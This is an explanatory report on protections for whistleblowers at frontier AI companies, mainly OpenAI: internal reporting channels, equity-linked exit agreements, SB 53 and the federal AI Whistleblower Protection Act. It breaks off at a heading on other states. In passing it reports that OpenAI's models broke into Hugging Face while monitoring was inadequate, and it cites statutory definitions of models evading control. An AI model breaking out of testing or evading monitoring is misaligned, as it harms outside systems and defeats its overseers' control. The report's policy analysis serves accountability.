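AIWI mostly criticizes OpenAI's policy for what it omits. In the policy, OpenAI does not commit to SB 53's monthly updates, quarterly briefings or annual notices, or to a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. It offers no appeal, publishes no figures on how the system performs, and doesn't establish that its promise not to retaliate is legally binding beyond what statutes already require. AIWI advocates for whistleblowers and reviewed only the written policy, and it accepts that OpenAI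 may do some of these things in practice. But an employee deciding whether to report has little information beyond the policy.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a route with firmer deadlines. Any employee can flag suspected incidents, defined as unexpected model behaviour, for review by the safety and alignment teams. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex ones may take longer. A report through this route can lead to publication, which OpenAI does not promise under its Raising Concerns Policy. But the route covers only what models do, so an executive's decision to test them without monitoring would probably not qualify.

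### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. It comes from interviews with current and former insiders, who may be more worried than their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. One interviewee said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using them would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. OpenAI's 2026 definition of retaliation includes isolating someone or singling them out, but such treatment is hard to prove.

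AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase a person's risk. That may be true, but the 90% figure doesn't establish it. If most people report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if that route is no more dangerous than any other. A fair comparison would need the retaliation rate among people who report internally and the rate among those who go straight to a regulator.

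Staff also watch what happens to colleagues. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 said their dismissal was having a chilling effect, while the company said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

### The monitoring warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed the concerns or acted on them too slowly. The New York Times, which saw the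 messages, reported the story, and DT Next also published it as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took any security reports or concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" and had slowed some AI development. He did not dispute the emails in his published remarks.

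In October, twenty House Democrats wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter about the incident (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). That reply had referred lawmakers to a conference talk, a blog post and outside reviews, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. The Democrats asked for answers to new questions by 13 November.

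Acting on the warnings might well have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught it in time, but this supports the point only partly, because those monitors are newer than anything the executives could have switched on that spring. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the company wrote in its August report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The two employees had pointed to the underlying weakness before the break-in, although nothing published suggests they knew that models were already getting out.

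Their emails reached people with the power to act, who replied but were also trying to meet the release schedule. A report through the Integrity Line would have put the compliance team between the senders and those people, and a report that qualified under SB 53 should have appeared in a quarterly summary to directors.

It is not clear that the directors would have done more. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that staff had been raising concerns about OpenAI's security with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

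### Signs that a channel does not work

Some of these signs are visible only to staff, but a journalist or regulator can ask about any of them.

- The person who decides on the report is the person whose decision it questions, or someone who works for them.
- The answer is about the schedule. An executive who has weighed a risk can say why it is acceptable, and "we need to ship" doesn't do that.
- The reporter hears nothing for a month. For a report covered by SB 53, that silence may itself be a violation.
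- Several people raise the same concern over months and each gets treated as the first.
- Compliance closes safety reports as "business decisions" without recording who made the decision and what they knew.
- The company can't say how many reports it received last year or how many led to a change. A count of zero at a company with thousands of staff is more likely to mean that people don't trust the line than that they have no concerns.
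- New employees can't find the policy, or longer-serving ones advise them not to use it.

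## Contracts and equity terms that keep staff silent

An employee whose internal report changes nothing may want to take it outside the company, but contracts may restrict this. Technology companies often require new staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to share confidential information. Some companies also ask staff, often when they leave, to agree to a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even if it relies only on public facts.

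Employees may also have a lot of money at stake. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them, over several years. Most of these shares don't trade on a stock market, so employees often have to wait until the company lets them sell in a tender offer. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that control over these sales gives companies enormous leverage. That leverage can continue after an employee leaves, since a former employee may hold shares for years before getting a chance to sell.

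An employee who signed a forced arbitration clause must take any dispute it covers to a private arbitrator instead of a court, so a company accused of retaliation can keep the evidence and the result out of public view.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI combined several of these terms. It had asked departing staff to agree never to disparage the company since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff in 2024 that the threat to departing staff's shares had been in the exit documents since 2019.

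Under those documents, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested shares. By signing, they promised not to disparage OpenAI, agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke the agreement. In at least two cases the company allowed only seven days, and it pushed back when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. When one person refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, which would have left him with shares he had no way to sell.

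The secrecy term hid the arrangement from the public and from many current employees. It came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote online that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to disclose its secrets.

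Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported the exit terms on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised publicly the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement.

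Documents leaked to Vox a few days later cast doubt on the second claim. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Altman signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that holds staff equity, and those documents gave OpenAI wide discretion to cancel shares. Chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a 2025 court declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge and involvement. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

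OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and promised to release former staff unless the obligation was mutual. The releases varied. One former employee's email lifted the ban on disparagement but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so the employee asked human resources for permission before telling anyone. Another email said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated from a list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly confirmed their release.

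Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June, would not enforce them in agreements already signed, and would let people say that they had signed such an agreement.

### The SEC complaint and the senators' letters

By July 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes an accompanying letter dated 1 July that urged the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage reporting to regulators.

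The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff had to give up any government award for a tip. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. This last term would have been the most damaging, because asking for consent would have warned OpenAI that a report was coming.

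On 22 July, Schatz (2024) and four other senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI agreed to the first request. On the second, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not address tender offers. It had earlier told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

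Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether it had granted those requests. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff who went to any government agency, and that it had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May, according to the Press Herald (2024). The releases it had sent were narrower than this claim because they excluded mutual provisions. A week later, Warren and Trahan (2024) asked which document governs if the employee handbook conflicts with an employment agreement, which an employee would need to know before relying on the handbook's promise.

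No SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint has become public. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) described the complaint as unresolved in June 2025. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have closed the matter or still be pursuing it. OpenAI had already begun to back away from the terms within a day of the press report, six weeks before the letter to the SEC. Kokotajlo's case helped prompt the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against protected reports and bar forced arbitration of retaliation claims.

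### What a contract cannot forbid

The complaint concerned SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which prohibits any person from impeding someone's direct communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such communication breaks the rule.

A company can also break the rule merely by putting the wrong clause in a contract. The SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026) found that the shoe retailer had done so with separation agreements in which staff gave up their right to whistleblower awards. About 148 people had signed them, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a note for corporate lawyers. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) adds that the SEC did not need to show that Foot Locker had enforced the clause or deterred anyone, and that the company had removed the clause before the SEC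 contacted it. Foot Locker paid $148,000 without admitting the findings.

Adding an exception for whistleblowers does not always fix a clause that discourages reporting. Two Sigma, an investment firm, included such an exception in its separation agreements but also required departing staff to state whether they had already filed complaints. According to the National Law Review, the SEC decided that the exception protected only future reports and did not fix the problem.

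These penalties are small for a frontier developer. Foot Locker paid about $1,000 per agreement. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over attempts to impede reporting, and the largest penalty was $18 million, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers*. Nine people in Kokotajlo's position would together have had about that much in shares at stake. Companies have settled these cases, so courts have not tested how far the rule reaches.

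The rule also covers only securities law. To bring AI safety within it, the OpenAI whistleblowers argued that a company which fails to meet its public safety commitments misleads its investors. Wilson and colleagues note that this theory, like other deception claims, does not help staff at a company that made no such commitments.

Trade-secret law has a wider exception. An employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or prosecution. But since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses one in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosure in a court complaint filed under seal. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower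 legislation* points out.

SB 53 probably makes this immunity more useful to AI staff. Before 2026, an employee with confidential proof that their company had ignored its safety framework might have struggled to name a law the company had broken. Now they can cite SB 53 if the company published the framework under that law.

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside their company. It also bars employers from adopting policies that prevent such reports. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for frontier AI staff, most of whom work in the state. Like the trade-secret immunity, it covers only reports of suspected violations of law, but SB 53 partly fills that gap for the most serious risks.

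Beyond these statutes, courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but an employee can't safely predict when a court will refuse.

### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

A clause can silence people even if it never reaches a court. Employees may not know that it is void, or may not want to spend years and a lot of money proving it. Wilson and colleagues report that one AI worker told interviewers they knew of no government channel for reporting concerns and believed that using one would have breached their confidentiality agreements. That belief would have kept the worker quiet even though it may well have been wrong, depending on what they wanted to report.

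The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the same problem across industries in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). GAO reports that potential whistleblowers may not understand their protections, and that some fear being blacklisted across their field more than retaliation at their own company. The evidence came largely from interviews with four agencies and six organisations, so it supports the explanation but does not measure how many people stay silent.

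Former OpenAI staff differ on how much the exit agreement affected them. One who had signed it wrote, in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that financial penalties had never influenced their decisions and that they had assumed the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Lawyers later told them the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The former employee thought ordinary confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies restrained safety criticism more, since a company can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. They also wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. Removing non-disparagement clauses would leave these other pressures in place.

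Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, criticise the current federal bills for making silencing agreements unenforceable without penalising the companies that impose them. This helps someone who has already spoken and needs a defence, but does little for a person still deciding whether to speak. They want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 by penalising companies for imposing such agreements at all, and to list cancelling equity as a form of retaliation. Both changes seem worthwhile, since a company currently risks little by including a clause that a court might refuse to enforce.

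A company can also reduce the deterrent by telling staff in writing that no agreement prevents them from reporting safety concerns. In the Future of Life Institute's scoring, which AIWI cites, only Anthropic received full marks for such a statement, while OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection, though their contracts do not necessarily forbid safety reports.

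### What one researcher stands to lose

The sums in this example are hypothetical and before tax. A researcher at a private AI company in California earns $350,000 a year and holds $2 million in vested shares and $1.2 million in unvested ones. The company fires the researcher after learning that they spoke to a journalist. The researcher needs nine months to find similar work.

| At stake | Loss |
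|---|---|
| Nine months' salary | $262,500 |
| Unvested shares, which the researcher forfeits on leaving | $1,200,000 |
| Legal fees | $100,000 |
| Vested shares, if the company cancels them or blocks their sale | $0 to $2,000,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,562,500 to $3,562,500** |

The lower total probably overstates the loss, because a new employer would usually offer shares too. If these replaced half of the unvested shares, the loss would fall to $962,500. The researcher might also recover some of the loss through a retaliation claim, though perhaps years later.

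The vested shares show how a doubtful clause can deter staff even if the company will probably never enforce it. Suppose the researcher sees a 10% chance of losing the $2 million in shares. The expected loss is $200,000, but the risk is worse than that for someone with most of their wealth in the shares. If the shares make up 85% of the household's wealth, as Kokotajlo's did, the household has about $2.35 million in total and would keep only 15% of it if it lost them. Economists often assume that losing a given fraction of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth (logarithmic utility). On that assumption, the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 17% of the household's wealth, because 0.15 to the power of 0.1 is about 0.83. That is roughly $407,000, or twice the expected loss.

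A work visa could matter more than any of these sums. If the researcher has 60 days after losing the job to find a new sponsor or leave the country, a nine-month job search would mean leaving the United States as well as losing the salary. A partner or children might have to move too.

A researcher who wants to criticise their employer risks less by waiting. After resigning, they have already given up their salary and unvested shares, so speaking mainly endangers the vested ones. Once they have sold those, they risk only legal costs and damages. A company that decides when former staff can sell therefore has some control over when they can criticise it without risking their shares. But their information gets older while they wait, and a warning about a model may be of little use after its release.

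### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Public disclosure can also be dangerous. A whistleblower who warns that a model can help build a weapon might reveal how to make it do so.

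These arguments justify restricting what staff publish, but they are a much weaker case for restricting confidential reports to government. Wilson and colleagues observe that a regulator is not a competitor, and that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even if the testing method is. An employee could report that a company skipped a promised test without describing the test. Wilson and colleagues also say there are few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets, but current law punishes public disclosure, and a looser law might produce more cases. A regulator also has to store what it receives securely, or someone could steal the secrets from it.

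The case for confidentiality doesn't justify non-disparagement clauses, because a former employee who criticises a company using public facts reveals no secret. If the criticism is false, the company can sue for defamation. Confidentiality also doesn't explain why OpenAI required staff to hide the existence of the agreement. That requirement protected the company's reputation and made it harder for outsiders to tell whether former staff were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed the agreement.

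## Legal protection against retaliation

A company that can't enforce a contract against a whistleblower can often still fire them. US employers may generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids, and no single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. As LawAI explains, Congress has passed separate laws for particular subjects, such as railway safety and food. It has passed none for AI, so an AI employee has to rely on an existing law that covers their report.

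Five questions decide whether a law fits:

1. Whom does it cover?
2. What may they report?
3. Who may receive the report?
4. What must the whistleblower prove if the employer retaliates?
5. What can the whistleblower win?

A whistleblower must meet all of the first three conditions to be protected. Someone who accurately reports a serious danger may have no protection if they are a contractor or send the report to a newspaper.

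### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. Under the text on FindLaw, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, but they don't have to be right. They may report to a government agency, to a manager with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not cover reports to journalists.

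The law applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job. This matters for safety testers because, as Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, employers in some other states can argue that a tester who reported a danger was only doing their job. The section also bars an employer from punishing someone it suspects of reporting, someone who refuses to take part in illegal activity, or a relative of a whistleblower. The protection for relatives is relevant in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI.

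The section does not cover independent contractors, such as self-employed testers. But its definition of "employer" includes a "client employer", which broadly means a business that uses workers supplied by a labour contractor. A tester employed by a staffing agency and placed at an AI company may therefore have a claim against the AI company.

The section's exception for trade secrets could cause trouble for AI staff, because the section does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity from lawsuits and prosecution does not cover dismissal. A company could argue that it fired an engineer for handing over test data, not for reporting a violation. An engineer can reduce this risk by reporting that a safeguard is missing without describing how the model works.

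The employee's burden of proof is fairly light. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), California's Supreme Court confirmed that a two-step test in section 1102.6 governs these claims, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). The employee first has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

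In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under section 1102.6, the timing would help her show that her objections contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would need strong evidence of its own reason. But the section would apply only if she had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a violation of law, so arguing only that the launch was unwise would not be enough.

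California's SB 497, which took effect in 2024, creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of their exercising certain rights. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason, and the employee must then show that the reason is a pretext. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 497* (2023), places the presumption in the state's equal pay law and in section 98.6, which protects the exercise of rights under the Labor Code. Section 1102.5 does not itself contain the presumption, so a whistleblower would probably have to claim it through section 98.6.

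The senator who wrote the bill argued that workers needed the change because the state had dismissed just over 90% of the retaliation complaints in its most recent report. That figure covers all Labor Code complaints, including ones about overtime, and some were presumably weak. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a favourable legal test leads to many victories. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the presumption because courts already considered timing, and 90 days may mean little if the employee was promoted during that time.

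An employee who wins can recover damages and may recover legal fees. Section 98.6 also provides for reinstatement and lost wages. The civil penalty, which goes to the employee, is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so only the damages are likely to deter it.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 added whistleblower sections to the Labor Code that apply only to frontier developers. Their main improvement is that some employees may now report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this an important extension of California law, but the conditions are strict.

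These sections protect only a "covered employee", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury or property loss, and a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only the team that handles catastrophic risk.

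A covered employee may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

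The definition therefore leaves out some very serious dangers. LawAI notes that it excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. It also excludes a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents. An employee would also have to estimate the damage from a kind of accident that has never happened. Illinois protects any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

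Covered employees may send a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may exclude members of Congress. The statute does not protect public disclosure, even of an imminent disaster. A whistleblower can use the attorney general's existing hotline, but the law does not require the office to keep a caller's identity confidential.

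The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.6. A covered employee can also ask for an injunction that keeps them in their job while the case continues. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and may not suspend the order during an appeal. An injunction could matter more than damages to someone whose work visa or unvested shares depend on staying employed. LawAI explains that the Labor Code gives similar help to any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

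Covered employees may also have an advantage over their colleagues because SB 53's whistleblower sections do not repeat the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5. A risk analyst who had to include confidential test results to explain a danger would therefore have stronger protection under SB 53.

Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel as the law intends and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

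### When a broken promise is a broken law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many AI safety promises are voluntary. Before 2026, an engineer who accurately reported that their company had skipped a promised safety test might have had no protection.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, described a hypothetical company whose staff find that a new model's safeguards can be bypassed with some effort. The model can then carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that employees consider easy to get around, misrepresents its test results in public and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for telling the government would have any legal recourse, because it was uncertain whether the company had broken a law.

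Even then, the gap was only partial. A breach of consumer protection law counts as a violation under section 1102.5, so an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company had misled the public could have argued that the section applied. But few people would think of that argument, so the employee would have needed a good lawyer to make it.

SB 53 offers a more direct route. The argument has three steps:

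1. A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.
2. Failing to do so is a violation in itself, as Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* shows.
3. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of a state statute.

Any employee of such a company, including one with no safety duties, can therefore report a breach of the framework to the government or to a manager with authority over them. SB 53 supports this reading because it states that its own whistleblower sections do not limit the right of other employees to report violations under section 1102.5. LawAI reaches the same conclusion. No court appears to have tested this reading, but each step follows closely from the statutory text.

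The reasonable-basis standard helps employees most where the wording of a promise is unclear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about whether the company's framework required certain safeguards. If a framework under SB 53 contained similar wording, the attorney general could win a penalty only by showing that the company's reading was wrong. An employee would need only a reasonable basis for the stricter reading to be protected, even if that reading was later rejected.

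The route is still narrow because the duty to follow a framework applies only to large frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the definition. Staff elsewhere may have to work out whether their employer has crossed the thresholds for computing power and revenue. Anthropic has published a framework to satisfy SB 53, which would give its employees a reasonable basis for believing that the law applies to them.

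The route also covers only promises in the document that the company uses to comply with SB 53. For promises made elsewhere, an employee has to rely on the rules against misleading statements. SB 53 includes one such rule, which applies wherever the company makes the statement. If a company said publicly that it monitored dangerous tests and an employee knew that it did not, the employee could report the false statement even if no framework required monitoring. But an old promise that the company no longer repeats may not be a false statement.

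In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, the danger itself would not qualify under SB 53, because the damage falls below $1 billion and a person directs the attack. The employee would have protection if the weak safeguards breached the company's SB 53 framework, or if its public statements were misleading enough to violate state law. But if the company had promised little and said nothing false, the employee could know of a danger to critical infrastructure and still have no protection under California law for reporting it.

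### Federal securities law

Two federal statutes protect people who report fraud on investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. The burden of proof resembles California's. The remedies, which include reinstatement and back pay, aim to put the employee where they would have been without the retaliation.

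*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's narrow interpretations of the law in its early years led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors. Google DeepMind's US staff can use the law because their parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but employees of privately held developers mostly cannot.

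The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 does not depend on a company's stock market listing in the same way, and it entitles whistleblowers to double back pay. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that employees must report to the SEC before the company retaliates to be protected under the Act's anti-retaliation provision. This excludes employees who have told only their manager, as most people do first.

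Both laws require a connection to investors. An employee who argued, as the OpenAI whistleblowers did, that a broken safety promise misleads investors would have to explain why the promise mattered to investors. This is easier after a breach has caused an expensive incident, so securities law is a weak substitute for a safety law when an employee is trying to prevent such an incident.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

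Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. It would be the first federal law written to protect AI insiders.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. It would cover reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger threatened fewer than 50 lives.

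Under the bill, a whistleblower could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. The bill does not cover disclosures to the press. Bullock and Arnold consider this exclusion a sensible way to protect trade secrets. They add that fears of highly speculative future harms would probably not be covered either.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The employee would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. A successful claimant would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees. The company could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

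The bill generally allows whistleblowers six years to sue, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). But they must first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures borrowed from an aviation law that allows only 90 days for a complaint. Unless Congress clarifies the text, someone who relies on the six-year limit might miss the 90-day deadline and lose the right to sue.

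#### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove these words. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" regardless of how anyone responded to it, and courts have interpreted that phrase for three decades. The added wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and the bill does not define an appropriate response.

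They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. A company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. If it had held two meetings and commissioned a review, for example, a court would have to decide whether that was enough before deciding whether the employee was protected.

The burden is slightly lighter than this, because the bill also protects information about conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation. An employee would only have to prove that they had good reason to think the response was inadequate. But that may be hard for a junior employee who cannot see what senior staff are doing about the problem.

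The wording could also leave the first person to raise a concern unprotected. Suppose a tester discovers a danger, tells a manager the next day and is fired the day after. The company has hardly had time to respond inappropriately, so it could argue that the tester's report did not concern a violation. A law meant to encourage early internal warnings should protect them at least as well as later reports.

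Removing the phrase would probably do more good than harm, though there are reasons to keep it. AI safety researchers routinely find dangers in their work, and a company that is already fixing one has arguably done nothing wrong. Employers may also fear that, without the phrase, every ordinary test report would become a protected disclosure, which could complicate a later dismissal for poor performance. But the burden of proof already deals with most of this problem, because a company can show that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

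#### What the bill leaves out

The definition of a violation covers only federal law. To be protected, an employee who reported that their company had ignored its SB 53 framework would have to show that the breach also involved a serious danger or a federal violation. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state AI laws to the definition and state attorneys general to the permitted recipients of reports. These additions matter because the laws that bind frontier developers to their safety documents have so far been state laws.

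They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count towards lost pay, and Gitau and colleagues cite a recent case, *Shah v. Skillz*, in which the court held that stock options were not wages. In the earlier example of a researcher who lost $262,500 in salary and $1.2 million in unvested shares, doubling only the salary would give $525,000. If a court also counted all of the lost shares as back pay, the award would be about $2.9 million, so most of the possible award depends on how the court treats equity.

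Other proposed amendments include a 90-day presumption of retaliation like California's, protection for employees whose visas depend on the company, and fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. The fines would address the objection that a rich company can treat compensation as a business expense, but they would probably provoke more opposition from industry than the current bill has.

#### Status

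The bill has wide support but has not passed. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that the bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions and that 22 groups wrote to the chair in support. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

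Congress has little time left to pass the bill. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers. The bill's bipartisan sponsorship may help its chances after that change, though it was not enough to get the bill through a Republican Senate.

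Whistleblower protection could also pass as part of a larger law. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* reports that the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, included such protection. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Other states

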